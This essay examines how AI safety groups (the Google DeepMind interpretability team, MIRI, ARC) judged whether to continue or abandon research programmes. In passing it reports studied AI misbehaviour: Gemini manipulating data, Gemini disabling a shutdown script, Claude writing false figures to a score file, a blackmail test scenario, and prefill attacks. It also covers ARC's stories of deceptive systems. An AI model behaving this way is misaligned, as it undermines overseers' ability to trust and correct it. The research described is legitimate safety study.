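Ngo and Shah disagreed mainly about whether work that might backfire is still worth doing. Ngo considered only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability robustly good, and was unsure whether much of the rest helped or harmed. Shah agreed that any part of the field might make things worse, but expected the total effect to be clearly positive. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah found that hard to reconcile with Ngo's low opinion of engineering, because many ordinary improvements should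 be able to change an outcome that uncertain.

The Newton example is good evidence that requiring a theory of change would rule out some research that leads to breakthroughs. It doesn't show how often undirected research produces them, since people who followed their curiosity for ten years and found nothing are rarely remembered. The Google DeepMind team conceded that the most important insights might come from undirected work, that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do, and that part of the field should do it. It argued only that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team also admitted that it had trouble telling whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular was overcrowded, so that claim is based on an impression.

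One participant in the discussion criticized curiosity too, arguing that it had driven AI progress for most of the field's history and so had helped create the danger. David Bau, an interpretability researcher who had commented on a draft of the team's statement, responded to the statement with an essay called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

### Hendrycks on a foreseeable result

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course in public, since most people do it quietly. But he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities, and had since published criticisms of it. He blamed the field's long commitment on a culture of genius worship, particularly of Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did much to establish mechanistic interpretability.

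Unlike most critics, Hendrycks has a dated record of his criticism. If outsiders could see by 2021 that the approach was unpromising, then for years the team failed to listen as well as to measure. The team partly agreed, thanking Shah for having been right about many of its points well before the team was and crediting several others with making them earlier.

Leaving a subject off a list is still a weak prediction, because it doesn't specify what failure would look like or when it would happen. Complete reverse-engineering has gone about as Hendrycks expected. The Sonnet 4.5 case is harder for him to explain, because people whose skills came from interpretability repaired a safety test that had stopped working. He could reply that the repair needed only subtraction, which people could have learned to do without years of work on SAEs.

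### Proxies that drift from the goal

The team's own example of a bad proxy was a benchmark full of explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". A lie detector that catches only such admissions would do very well on the benchmark but miss a model that was lying strategically.

One commenter applied the same point to prefill attacks, in which researchers write the opening of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model finish it. This works well today partly because current models don't check for it. The commenter wanted to train models to check for prefills and then see which methods still worked. A team member answered that such models are useful for testing one narrow expectation about the future, but a real model is better whenever it shows the relevant behaviour. Both positions depend on a guess about which differences between present and future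 models will matter.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh makes the broader complaint that the pragmatic approach compares interpretability methods, which take extra effort, with simple methods that don't. Yogesh argues that only work that beats the baseline will survive, whether or not anyone understood the model better. That is a fair description of the incentive. The team would presumably reply that correctly predicting what a model will do can itself be a proxy task, so understanding counts if it leads to a testable prediction.

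### The team's work since December 2025

Less than three weeks after the statement, the team released a large new collection of SAEs and related tools for the company's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presented the release as help for the AI safety community. The release is compatible with the statement, although it looks like a reversal. The team had always kept SAEs for finding things nobody had thought to look for, and other researchers could use the tools even if the team had moved on. The announcement carried the name "Language Model Interpretability Team", without the word "mechanistic".

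In 2026 the team published a series of short research updates that contain little interpretability in the older sense. The first, Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, reported a result that complicates the Sonnet 4.5 case. It examined Gemini in three sets of artificial scenarios. One set had 40 situations in which a task conflicts with ethics, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data are missing. The team used another language model to classify, from Gemini's private reasoning, what kind of situation Gemini took itself to be in.

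Gemini behaved better than usual when it identified its situation as a trap or a safety test, and worse when it identified it as a puzzle or a role in a simulation. In one run it identified a "classic AI ethics test", then concluded that the test was an incredibly clever puzzle and manipulated the data anyway. The team acknowledged that it had evidence only of a correlation.

Making Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested was informative because any misbehaviour that appeared would be worth reporting. The same experiment on Gemini might show only that an altered model behaves better, which is weak evidence that it is aligned. Suppressing test awareness is therefore a good proxy task for some models but a poor one for others, which the team learned by looking at a second model.

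The third update tested which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text, and trained them on the company's example conversations without later stages such as reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that these models closely resembled the finished products on tests of alignment, harmful requests and cheating. The team had expected otherwise, and decided to concentrate its interventions on the example conversations. In the fourth update, Engels and his colleagues then filtered that data. The path from observation to decision was short and public, as it was supposed to be under the pragmatic approach.

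The fifth update describes a difficult case for the two-week rule. The team wanted to give Gemini 3 Flash certain values by training it on documents that describe Gemini as having them, and then on conversations that demonstrate them. Training on the conversations worked well, but training on the documents at first did not, and it often damaged the model's general abilities. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* reports "many FTE weeks" (weeks of one person's full-time work) spent on the documents without a positive result. The team eventually found that the documents could work, possibly because it had started from an earlier stage of the model.

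This suggests that the team persisted well beyond the first bad results, and that persisting worked. It doesn't prove that the team broke its rule, since four people can use up eight person-weeks in two weeks, and the rule is strictest for projects without a proxy task. The project also shows a proxy diverging from what it was meant to measure. The early models could recite their new values when asked but did not reliably act on them in conversation, which the team noticed because it had tested both.

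None of these three studies needed access to a model's activations, although the team had listed work with model internals among its main advantages over other safety researchers. This is consistent with the team's advice to try the simplest method first, and it also gives some support to Ngo's fear that the original science would fade away. By June 2026, Conmy, who co-wrote the unlearning study, described his job as training Gemini to be better aligned and mechanistic interpretability as his previous work.

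### The Jacobian lens and other new methods

Meanwhile Anthropic went on developing tools for reading activations. In July 2026 it introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which shows which words a model is inclined to say at some point, even if it never says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build it in two steps. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculate:

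J = average of (change in the final layer's activations ÷ small change in layer ℓ's activations)

The average covers a thousand prompts and counts effects on the current word and all later ones. It removes connections that exist only in one particular text. J is a table of numbers, and to read a set of activations h, the researchers calculate:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm function rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading consists of the highest-scoring words.

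Changing these internal words changes what the model does. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" partway through. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports a result similar to the earlier one on Sonnet 4.5. In a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and the model never blackmailed anyone. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to tests, the model sometimes did blackmail. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model was writing false figures to a score file.

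The lens falls far short of complete reverse-engineering. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, its basic form covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Nanda, who wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request, called the work fantastic and expected the lens to be a useful but limited tool for forming hypotheses about odd behaviour. His response appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache et al., 2026) and includes a replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights.

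AXR Lab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* relays an objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel that, by Anthropic's own account, an older and simpler method, the logit lens, already captures much of the same structure. Hoel also looked at open models and found no clear division of their layers into the regions Anthropic describes. His objection about the logit lens resembles the one that weakened the case for SAEs, since both concern how much a new method adds to its baseline.

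The evidence for Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, is also unsettled. Viswanath quotes Nanda as saying he is not confident enough in the method to trust case studies that rely on it. Viswanath then inserted known concepts into a model's activations, and the method named them, with no false alarms in four control conditions. He acknowledged that identifying inserted concepts is an easier test than identifying a model's own unspoken reasoning.

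Google DeepMind's Nanda has since co-written work on a variant of the J-lens that is clearer in early layers, and on WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that tests how well such tools recover the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In 2024 the Google DeepMind team spent months improving SAEs before it had a test like that. The benchmark measures only this recovery, so researchers still have to show separately that a better score helps an auditor.

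The case for reading activations may also be growing. In 2025 the team often solved problems just by reading what a model had written. When Gemini disabled a shutdown script, for example, its written reasoning showed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. This method will reveal less if models can work out more silently. Nanda and his co-authors found that a model called Astra could do about 7.2 steps of arithmetic in a row without writing anything down, compared with 4.1 for the next best models.

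### Why other groups kept the ambitious goal

OpenAI took almost the opposite approach in November 2025. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training new models that are easier to trace from the start, with most connections set to zero so that each neuron has only a few dozen. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls this the project's "central research bet". Goodfire, an interpretability company, has continued to reverse-engineer ordinary networks by splitting up their weights instead of their activations. In 2026 it reported that its method could recover parts of the attention mechanism, which moves information between words.

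The SAE results were only weak evidence against either project. SAEs are meant to untangle the activations of an existing network, and their failures could come from that approach even if networks can be understood. Google DeepMind objected to easily traceable models for a different reason: it saw no sign that they were becoming cheap enough for frontier systems. OpenAI's researchers could agree that this was true in 2025 and still think the cost would fall.

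Anthropic had a practical reason to continue. Its interpretability researchers examine new Claude models before release, so even a partial tool can be useful within weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly set a 2027 target for interpretability. SAEs had also helped its researchers find a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. Google DeepMind counted this as a real contribution but noted that the researchers had access to the training data, and that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of that data for suspicious documents.

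A research topic's popularity is a poor guide to any of these choices. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford recalls that reinforcement learning went from very unpopular to the most popular subject in AI almost overnight in 2022. He prefers to judge interpretability claim by claim, and worries about steering people away from a subject that later turns out to matter.

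Groups can also agree on every claim and still choose differently because their alternatives differ. Suppose two groups each give ambitious interpretability a 25% chance of success and value success at 10, so continuing is worth 2.5 to each. A group should stay if its best alternative is worth 2 and leave if it is worth 3. Google DeepMind's researchers could move to training Gemini, where they could change a widely used model directly, but a company founded to do interpretability has no comparable alternative.

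## MIRI's changes of course, from agent foundations to policy

In December 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gave up on its favourite research programme, an engineering-heavy effort begun in 2017, without having a better one to move to. Its older programme, agent foundations, continued until June 2024, when MIRI closed the team after turning to policy and public communication. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led MIRI's research, gave slow progress as a reason for both decisions, but MIRI had an alternative it clearly preferred only in 2024.

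MIRI had changed course before. Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. MIRI (2024) recalls in a strategy update that they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The original plan depended on this assumption, which Yudkowsky rejected through reasoning rather than experiment. After looking into the problem, he decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on alignment instead. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in clear reasoning and in risks to humanity's survival. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations.

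### What counted as progress in agent foundations

Agent foundations started from the view that nobody understood intelligence well enough to state the alignment problem precisely, let alone solve it. MIRI (2018) calls the remedy "deconfusion", or making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares, who signed that account as MIRI's director, gave infinity as an example. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides? Such questions confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but a student today can avoid this confusion because later mathematicians developed better concepts and passed them on.

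MIRI wanted to do the same for concepts such as optimisation. Standard models of decision-making put the agent outside its environment, as a chess player sits outside the board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. MIRI hoped that solving these problems would help future developers understand the challenge of building a safe system, much as people needed Newton's mechanics before they could plan a trip to the Moon. It did not expect the solutions to tell engineers how to build one. The agenda depended on researchers being able to clear up enough of the confusion before anyone built AGI.

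Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, is an example of what counted as progress. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the weather well but uncertainty about mathematics badly, because it gives a probability of 1 to anything that follows from what you already accept. The rules of arithmetic determine whether some very distant digit of π is a 7, so on this theory anyone who accepts the rules should already be certain of the answer. But nobody knows the digit without calculating it, and 10% seems a sensible estimate of the chance that it is a 7.

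A logical inductor is a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. To define when those probabilities are good, the researchers treated each one as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. They imagined traders who buy and sell these tickets using strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The procedure is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

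Suppose the procedure kept the price of a $1 ticket on "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell a ticket on each digit, pay out about one time in ten, and make 20 cents per ticket on average. A logical inductor's prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents, unless the digits contain a pattern that a fast strategy could find. The researchers also produced an algorithm that meets this standard, though it is far too slow to use.

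Soares was excited by logical induction as a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier, rather than by any particular theorem or algorithm in it. He called this being a little less confused. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as mostly inane, since logical induction involved "no practical engineering at all". Machine learning researchers did not use it, and MIRI had not meant them to, so it is hard to say how much closer such a result brings anyone to an aligned AI system.

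### Forecasts on a five-point scale

MIRI did try to measure its progress. For 2015, 2016 and 2017, Soares forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each research area, and Scott Garrabrant took over the forecasts for 2018. On the scale they used, 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. Scores depended on the importance of the year's best results, so one large result counted for more than many small ones. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the figures below, with the forecast before each arrow and MIRI's later assessment after it.

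| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction (reasoning about mathematics, and about a world the reasoner is part of) | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting a system smarter than oneself) | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance (letting people correct mistakes in a system) | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
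| Value specification (giving a system the right goals) | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |
| The last three areas combined as "robust delegation" | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |

In the original five areas, MIRI met its forecast eight times out of 15, beat it four times and fell short three times. Two of the shortfalls were in error tolerance, where MIRI had expected modest progress in 2015 and 2016 but made only limited progress in both years.

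These shortfalls disappear under the categories that Garrabrant introduced in 2018. Six of the nine regrouped forecasts were exactly right, and MIRI exceeded the other three. The figure for robust delegation is always the highest of the three it replaces, so the good years for Vingean reflection hide the bad ones for error tolerance. In 2016 MIRI had expected a lot from error tolerance and value specification and little from Vingean reflection, and the opposite happened. MIRI itself wrote that this should count as several failed predictions, even though the regrouped figures made it look like a success.

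MIRI also graded itself, and Soares helped to assess his own forecasts. An outsider could read the published papers but would struggle to show that decision theory deserved a 2 or a 4 instead of a 3.

The main problem is that the scale has no connection to the time available, and a fair outside judge would not have fixed that. Decision theory made modest progress three years in a row, exactly as forecast. At that rate, the work might have needed five more years or fifty. MIRI closed the team in 2024 because results would not come in time, but another row of 3s would have been compatible with either continuing or stopping. A useful criterion would have named specific problems that MIRI had to solve by, say, 2020 to stay on schedule.

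The forecasts also left out research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon. That probably excluded most of the engineering programme, so the grades provide little evidence about the work MIRI gave up first.

### The engineering programme of 2017

By 2017 MIRI's leaders thought that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. MIRI (2017) announced that it would start testing ideas in software while continuing its work on agent foundations. It planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and to raise its budget from about $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It grew much faster than planned, and its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest (MIRI, 2025).

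The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to reduce their errors. Gradient descent can produce a capable system whose workings nobody designed or understands, and MIRI thought an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align. It wanted a method that was as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand from the start. The method did not have to be as fast or as easy to use as machine learning. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic.

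MIRI had reasons to expect faster progress in its newer research than in agent foundations, which needed a rare kind of mathematician. It now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could help advance the newer work, so more money and people would be useful.

It also explained in unusual detail why the research should matter, by reasoning backwards from a good future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what it wanted. To reach that period, someone would have to end the immediate danger from AI, most likely by using a limited AGI for a few specific engineering tasks. The AGI's developers would need a lead over rivals and a thorough understanding of how their system worked. They would therefore have to choose an approach to AGI that people could understand, and MIRI's research was supposed to help them choose one. MIRI added that it knew of no existing project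 that met all its conditions.

One vulnerable assumption in this plan was that alignment would influence how leading developers chose to build AGI. Each success of deep learning gave them more reason to keep using it. The approach of AGI therefore gave MIRI reason both to hurry and to doubt that anyone would adopt new foundations in time. Soares recognized part of this problem in 2018, when he wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the research's value would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems.

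### Research that outsiders could not check

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning most results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them. It worried that a better understanding of how to build alignable systems might also help people build more powerful ones. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely when they did not have to consider that risk before having an idea. Soares also thought explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few people. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

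MIRI openly said it expected the policy to bring less feedback from outside researchers and more trouble recruiting, and to make it harder for donors to judge whether the work deserved support. Donors and outside researchers would have had the most reason to object if the programme was going badly, but the policy left them little evidence except MIRI's own impressions.

Those impressions were very positive. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually open the way to all the basic problems of alignment. He conceded that the arguments for the work's importance were mostly abstract, with only weak support from demonstrations, but added that MIRI had long-term models of which kinds of short-term feats would indicate progress.

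A list of those feats would have been a good answer to the second of the five questions (what observation would count against the assumption?). MIRI could have recorded one without revealing its research. For example, it could have given someone outside the organisation a sealed list of what it expected to achieve by the end of 2020. That person could have opened the list after the deadline and reported how many items MIRI had achieved.

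### December 2020: "largely failed"

Two years and one month after that optimistic account, MIRI (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. There had been some warning in December 2019, when MIRI described its progress as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results.

The 2018 statement was a poor forecast, although the research did not quite die. Some staff left MIRI, some moved to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the programme, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. Because "die" and "soon" had no agreed meaning, a defender could argue that the forecast had come true.

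Soares was unsure whether the project had gone wrong because the team carried it out badly, because the problem was very hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Google DeepMind's team was similarly unsure why its sparse autoencoders had failed, but it had published its experiments, and critics such as Marks could argue about them. MIRI's announcement described no particular experiment, so an outsider could not apply Lakatos's test, which requires knowing what a programme predicted and whether the predictions came true.

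The more important reason for stopping was a deadline. Soares argued that AI alignment has to succeed before AGI arrives, so researchers are better off dropping work that is going too slowly for projects with a real chance of being ready in time. A group could have this reason to stop even if it still believed in its theory, and many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in theirs.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Suppose a programme needs another 20 years, and there is a 20% chance that AGI is more than 20 years away. Even if the theory is certain to be right, the programme has only a 20% chance of finishing in time. A rival project needs five years and has a 40% chance of working, and there is an 80% chance that AGI is more than five years away. The rival therefore has a 32% chance of succeeding in time, so the group should switch. If the rival has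 only a 20% chance of working, its chance of succeeding in time falls to 16%, and the group should stay with the slow programme.

So a deadline alone is not enough to justify leaving. In 2020 MIRI had no specific project to replace the old programme. It remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals it had seen from other groups, and said its next directions were unlikely to resemble them. It planned to search for something better, and pointed out that trying to rescue the old programme would leave less time for that search. Leaving without a new plan was a gamble, though a reasonable one for an organisation that expected the old programme to fail anyway.

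The deadline argument also depends on the cause of the failure, which Soares did not know. If the theory was wrong, more time would not have helped. But if the team had mainly made mistakes in carrying it out, fixing them might have taken six months instead of 20 years.

Agent foundations research was still producing results during this time. MIRI singled out two pieces of public work from 2020. Garrabrant proposed a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered.

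### The turn to policy in 2023

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, writing up its views and debating them with other researchers. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which made them think that AGI might need few further advances. Politicians and the public also took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a Senate forum that year by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

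In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it now aimed mainly at an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until recently it had placed more hope in a technical solution, because the political obstacles to such an agreement were obvious. It still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

The deadline also seemed close. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. But in a statement to the Senate, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that solving alignment might take several generations of research, though he was hopeful that people could do it eventually.

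This gap is a strong argument for seeking a halt but a weaker one for giving up on theory, because a successful halt would give slow research the time it needs. MIRI acknowledged that its pessimism about alignment research applied to a world in which policy fails to gain more time. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should instead enhance human minds and leave the problem to smarter successors. Anyone who accepts this has less reason to fund theorists now, however long a halt might last.

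Lisa Thiergart, who commented on the update before publication, disagreed with the overall choice, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote. She supported a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a system meets them. In her view, MIRI would achieve more by persuading government scientists and AI companies with strong technical arguments than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI later set up a technical governance team that does some of what she asked for. The team works mainly on how governments could stop AI development.

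### The end of the agent foundations team

In early 2024 MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research and expand its research staff. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that MIRI was supporting various technical programmes. At the end of June, the whole agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently.

In its June newsletter, MIRI called the team's work stellar but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own money while MIRI handled the administration, but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

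Abram Demski (2024), one of the researchers who lost their jobs, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He added that engaging with the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. More than a month later he had no new funding. But several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work, so at least some of his former colleagues saw value in it.

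Demski's main subject was the "tiling agents" problem of when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep properties such as safety and, more broadly, when one intelligence can justifiably trust another. He planned to continue this research, but in public. He had found highly secretive work exhausting and thought the lack of feedback had significantly slowed research. Some at MIRI believed the opposite, and MIRI had introduced secrecy partly to speed research up. If Demski is right, secrecy contributed to the slow progress that MIRI gave as a reason to stop.

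MIRI's answers to the five questions are similar for all three moves:

| Question | Leaving the engineering programme, 2020 | Turning to policy, 2023 | Closing agent foundations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it write down the assumption? | Yes, in detail | Partly: its 2017 plan relied mainly on a technical solution | Yes: understanding had to come before AGI |
| Did it name an observation that would count against it? | Not in public | No | No, although it had forecast progress for some years |
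| Did it set a threshold? | No | No | No |
| Did it set a date? | No, only "before AGI" | No | No, only "before AGI" |
| Did it say what it would do? | No, although it warned that most experiments fail | No | No: early in 2024 it still planned to continue its research |

Unlike MIRI's other changes of course, the turn to policy happened partly because the alternative had become more promising, as the public grew interested in AI risk. MIRI could hardly have set a date for that in advance, but it could have set a deadline for its agent foundations work, which it controlled and whose progress it had been forecasting since 2015.

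### The objection that few people had tried

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update thought it was far too early to despair of alignment research. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original lines of attack, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The commenter compared them to 19th-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress seemed impossible until Einstein changed the concepts, and then it came quickly. The commenter thought people might solve technical alignment, or become much less confused about it, within ten years.

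The estimate of 10 to 20 is rough, but the argument is sound within its limits, because researchers with the same background may all have made the same mistake. MIRI's experience is therefore weak evidence that people cannot solve alignment.

The example of Einstein does not show that a solution is likely within nine years. Like Ngo's appeal to Newton, it comes from the cases in which a breakthrough happened, and even then physicists had spent decades on the wrong idea. The objection does support funding several people with different starting points instead of one team with a shared outlook. MIRI had considered something similar in 2020, when one of its possible plans was to become a home for diverse approaches to alignment.

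Another participant in the discussion pointed out that MIRI was staking its reputation on alignment being very hard. This person argued that if researchers made real progress anyway, people should trust MIRI less on other subjects too and listen more to the groups that had judged the problem correctly. That would be a fair test of MIRI's judgement, but critics and supporters would first have to agree on what counts as real progress.

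### Whether theory is still too slow in 2026

MIRI is now mainly a policy and communications organisation. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. MIRI's median budget projection for 2026 was $8 million, of which it planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly on governance. It still supported what it called a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its governance researchers have drafted a treaty that, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. In June 2026 MIRI introduced a daily news service about AI (*Announcing*, 2026).

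Agent foundations research continues elsewhere on a small scale. The research organisation Iliad reserved about 35 places at a conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Iliad's *Announcing* lists decision theory and logical induction among the topics. Dellago has announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation named after a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Work on infra-Bayesianism also continued outside MIRI. In 2024 ALTER, a nonprofit that had supported this work, was splitting it off as a separate project.

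AI has become very good at mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas, they could use them for many other things. This progress could weaken MIRI's judgement that theory is too slow, because MIRI reached that judgement when people had to prove almost everything themselves.

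Some safety researchers are already using this ability. In *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) reports that the startup Resolution wanted a computer-checked version of a difficult theorem in geometry, as a basis for studying how neural networks generalise. One researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, which the agents then carried out in about a week at an estimated cost of $135,000. This turned a very large piece of theoretical work into a short project, although it was not agent foundations and the agents were closely following existing proofs.

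MIRI's public statements have treated such advances mainly as a warning. Its June 2026 newsletter mentions an OpenAI model that solved a well-known open problem in mathematics, and directs readers to a memo on what this means for AI capabilities. The newsletter does not discuss whether the same ability could speed up the research MIRI had stopped housing. On its website, MIRI says alignment is not on track to be solved before companies build smarter-than-human AI. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

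Faster proofs may not help agent foundations as much as they help other mathematics. MIRI wrote in 2018 that precisely naming a problem is half the battle, and that it was still confused about how to name the alignment problem. If a theory needs 10 more years to find the right definitions and another 10 to prove things about them, AI that makes only the proving ten times as fast would still leave 11 years of work, which is too long by Soares's estimate.

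But the two halves, definitions and proofs, may not be so separate. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, points out that in their field definitions and constructions develop together, and that an impossibility proof can show that researchers need to reformulate the problem. If agent foundations works the same way, faster proofs would also help people find better definitions. If both halves became ten times as fast, the theory would take two years instead of 20. The same AI systems could also bring AGI closer, so anyone who wants to repeat the deadline argument now has to re-estimate the speed of progress on both the theory and AGI.

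## Agendas that stated their own stopping conditions

MIRI's only deadline for agent foundations was "before AGI". Three other groups wrote down more specific criteria or checkpoints before they had results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group in Berkeley, has a rule for rejecting its own proposals. The researchers who launched developmental interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training, listed four ways they might be wrong and gave themselves six months for a first check. ARIA, a British research funding agency, funded part of its Safeguarded AI programme in stages so that it could reconsider before committing the largest sum.

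### How ARC rejects a proposal

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. A visitor recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ARC had a reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work.

Christiano wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. He dropped a proposal if he could tell a plausible story in which it produced an AI system that deceived people and resisted correction, or in which it cost far more than training an unsafe system. The story could be unlikely, as long as it was consistent with what people know about the world.

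This standard is very demanding, but it speeds up research. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers don't have to guess what AI will look like in ten years. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survived at 25–50%. If every method failed, he hoped to find a simple case in which misalignment seemed unavoidable, which would at least show why the problem was hard.

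Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described the procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a way it could fail. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, which would look fine on video. The system predicted the video by working out what would happen in the room, so in some sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train it to report this to people.

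One round goes like this:

1. The builder suggests adding a "reporter" to the system, which answers questions about what is happening. People train it on simple break-ins, where they can be sure of the right answers, and hope that it will also be honest about complicated ones.
2. The breaker supposes that the system and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are maps of how facts depend on one another, but that their maps contain different facts. The system's map might record what is at every point in space, while a person's records whether the diamond is in the vault.
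3. The builder describes the reporter they want. This "direct translator" checks the system's facts about every point in the vault, finds no diamond, and answers that it is gone.
4. The breaker describes a reporter they might get instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

The two reporters give identical answers about simple break-ins, so the training data cannot favour the honest one. They disagree only about the fake diamond, when it is too late, so the breaker wins the round.

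The breaker's story must describe a system that understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The builder can also argue that the story contradicts itself. Christiano once found such a contradiction in one of his own failure stories, which needed an AI system to simulate physics in full detail, including the computer running the simulation. He then found a more complicated version without the contradiction, so the proposal still failed.

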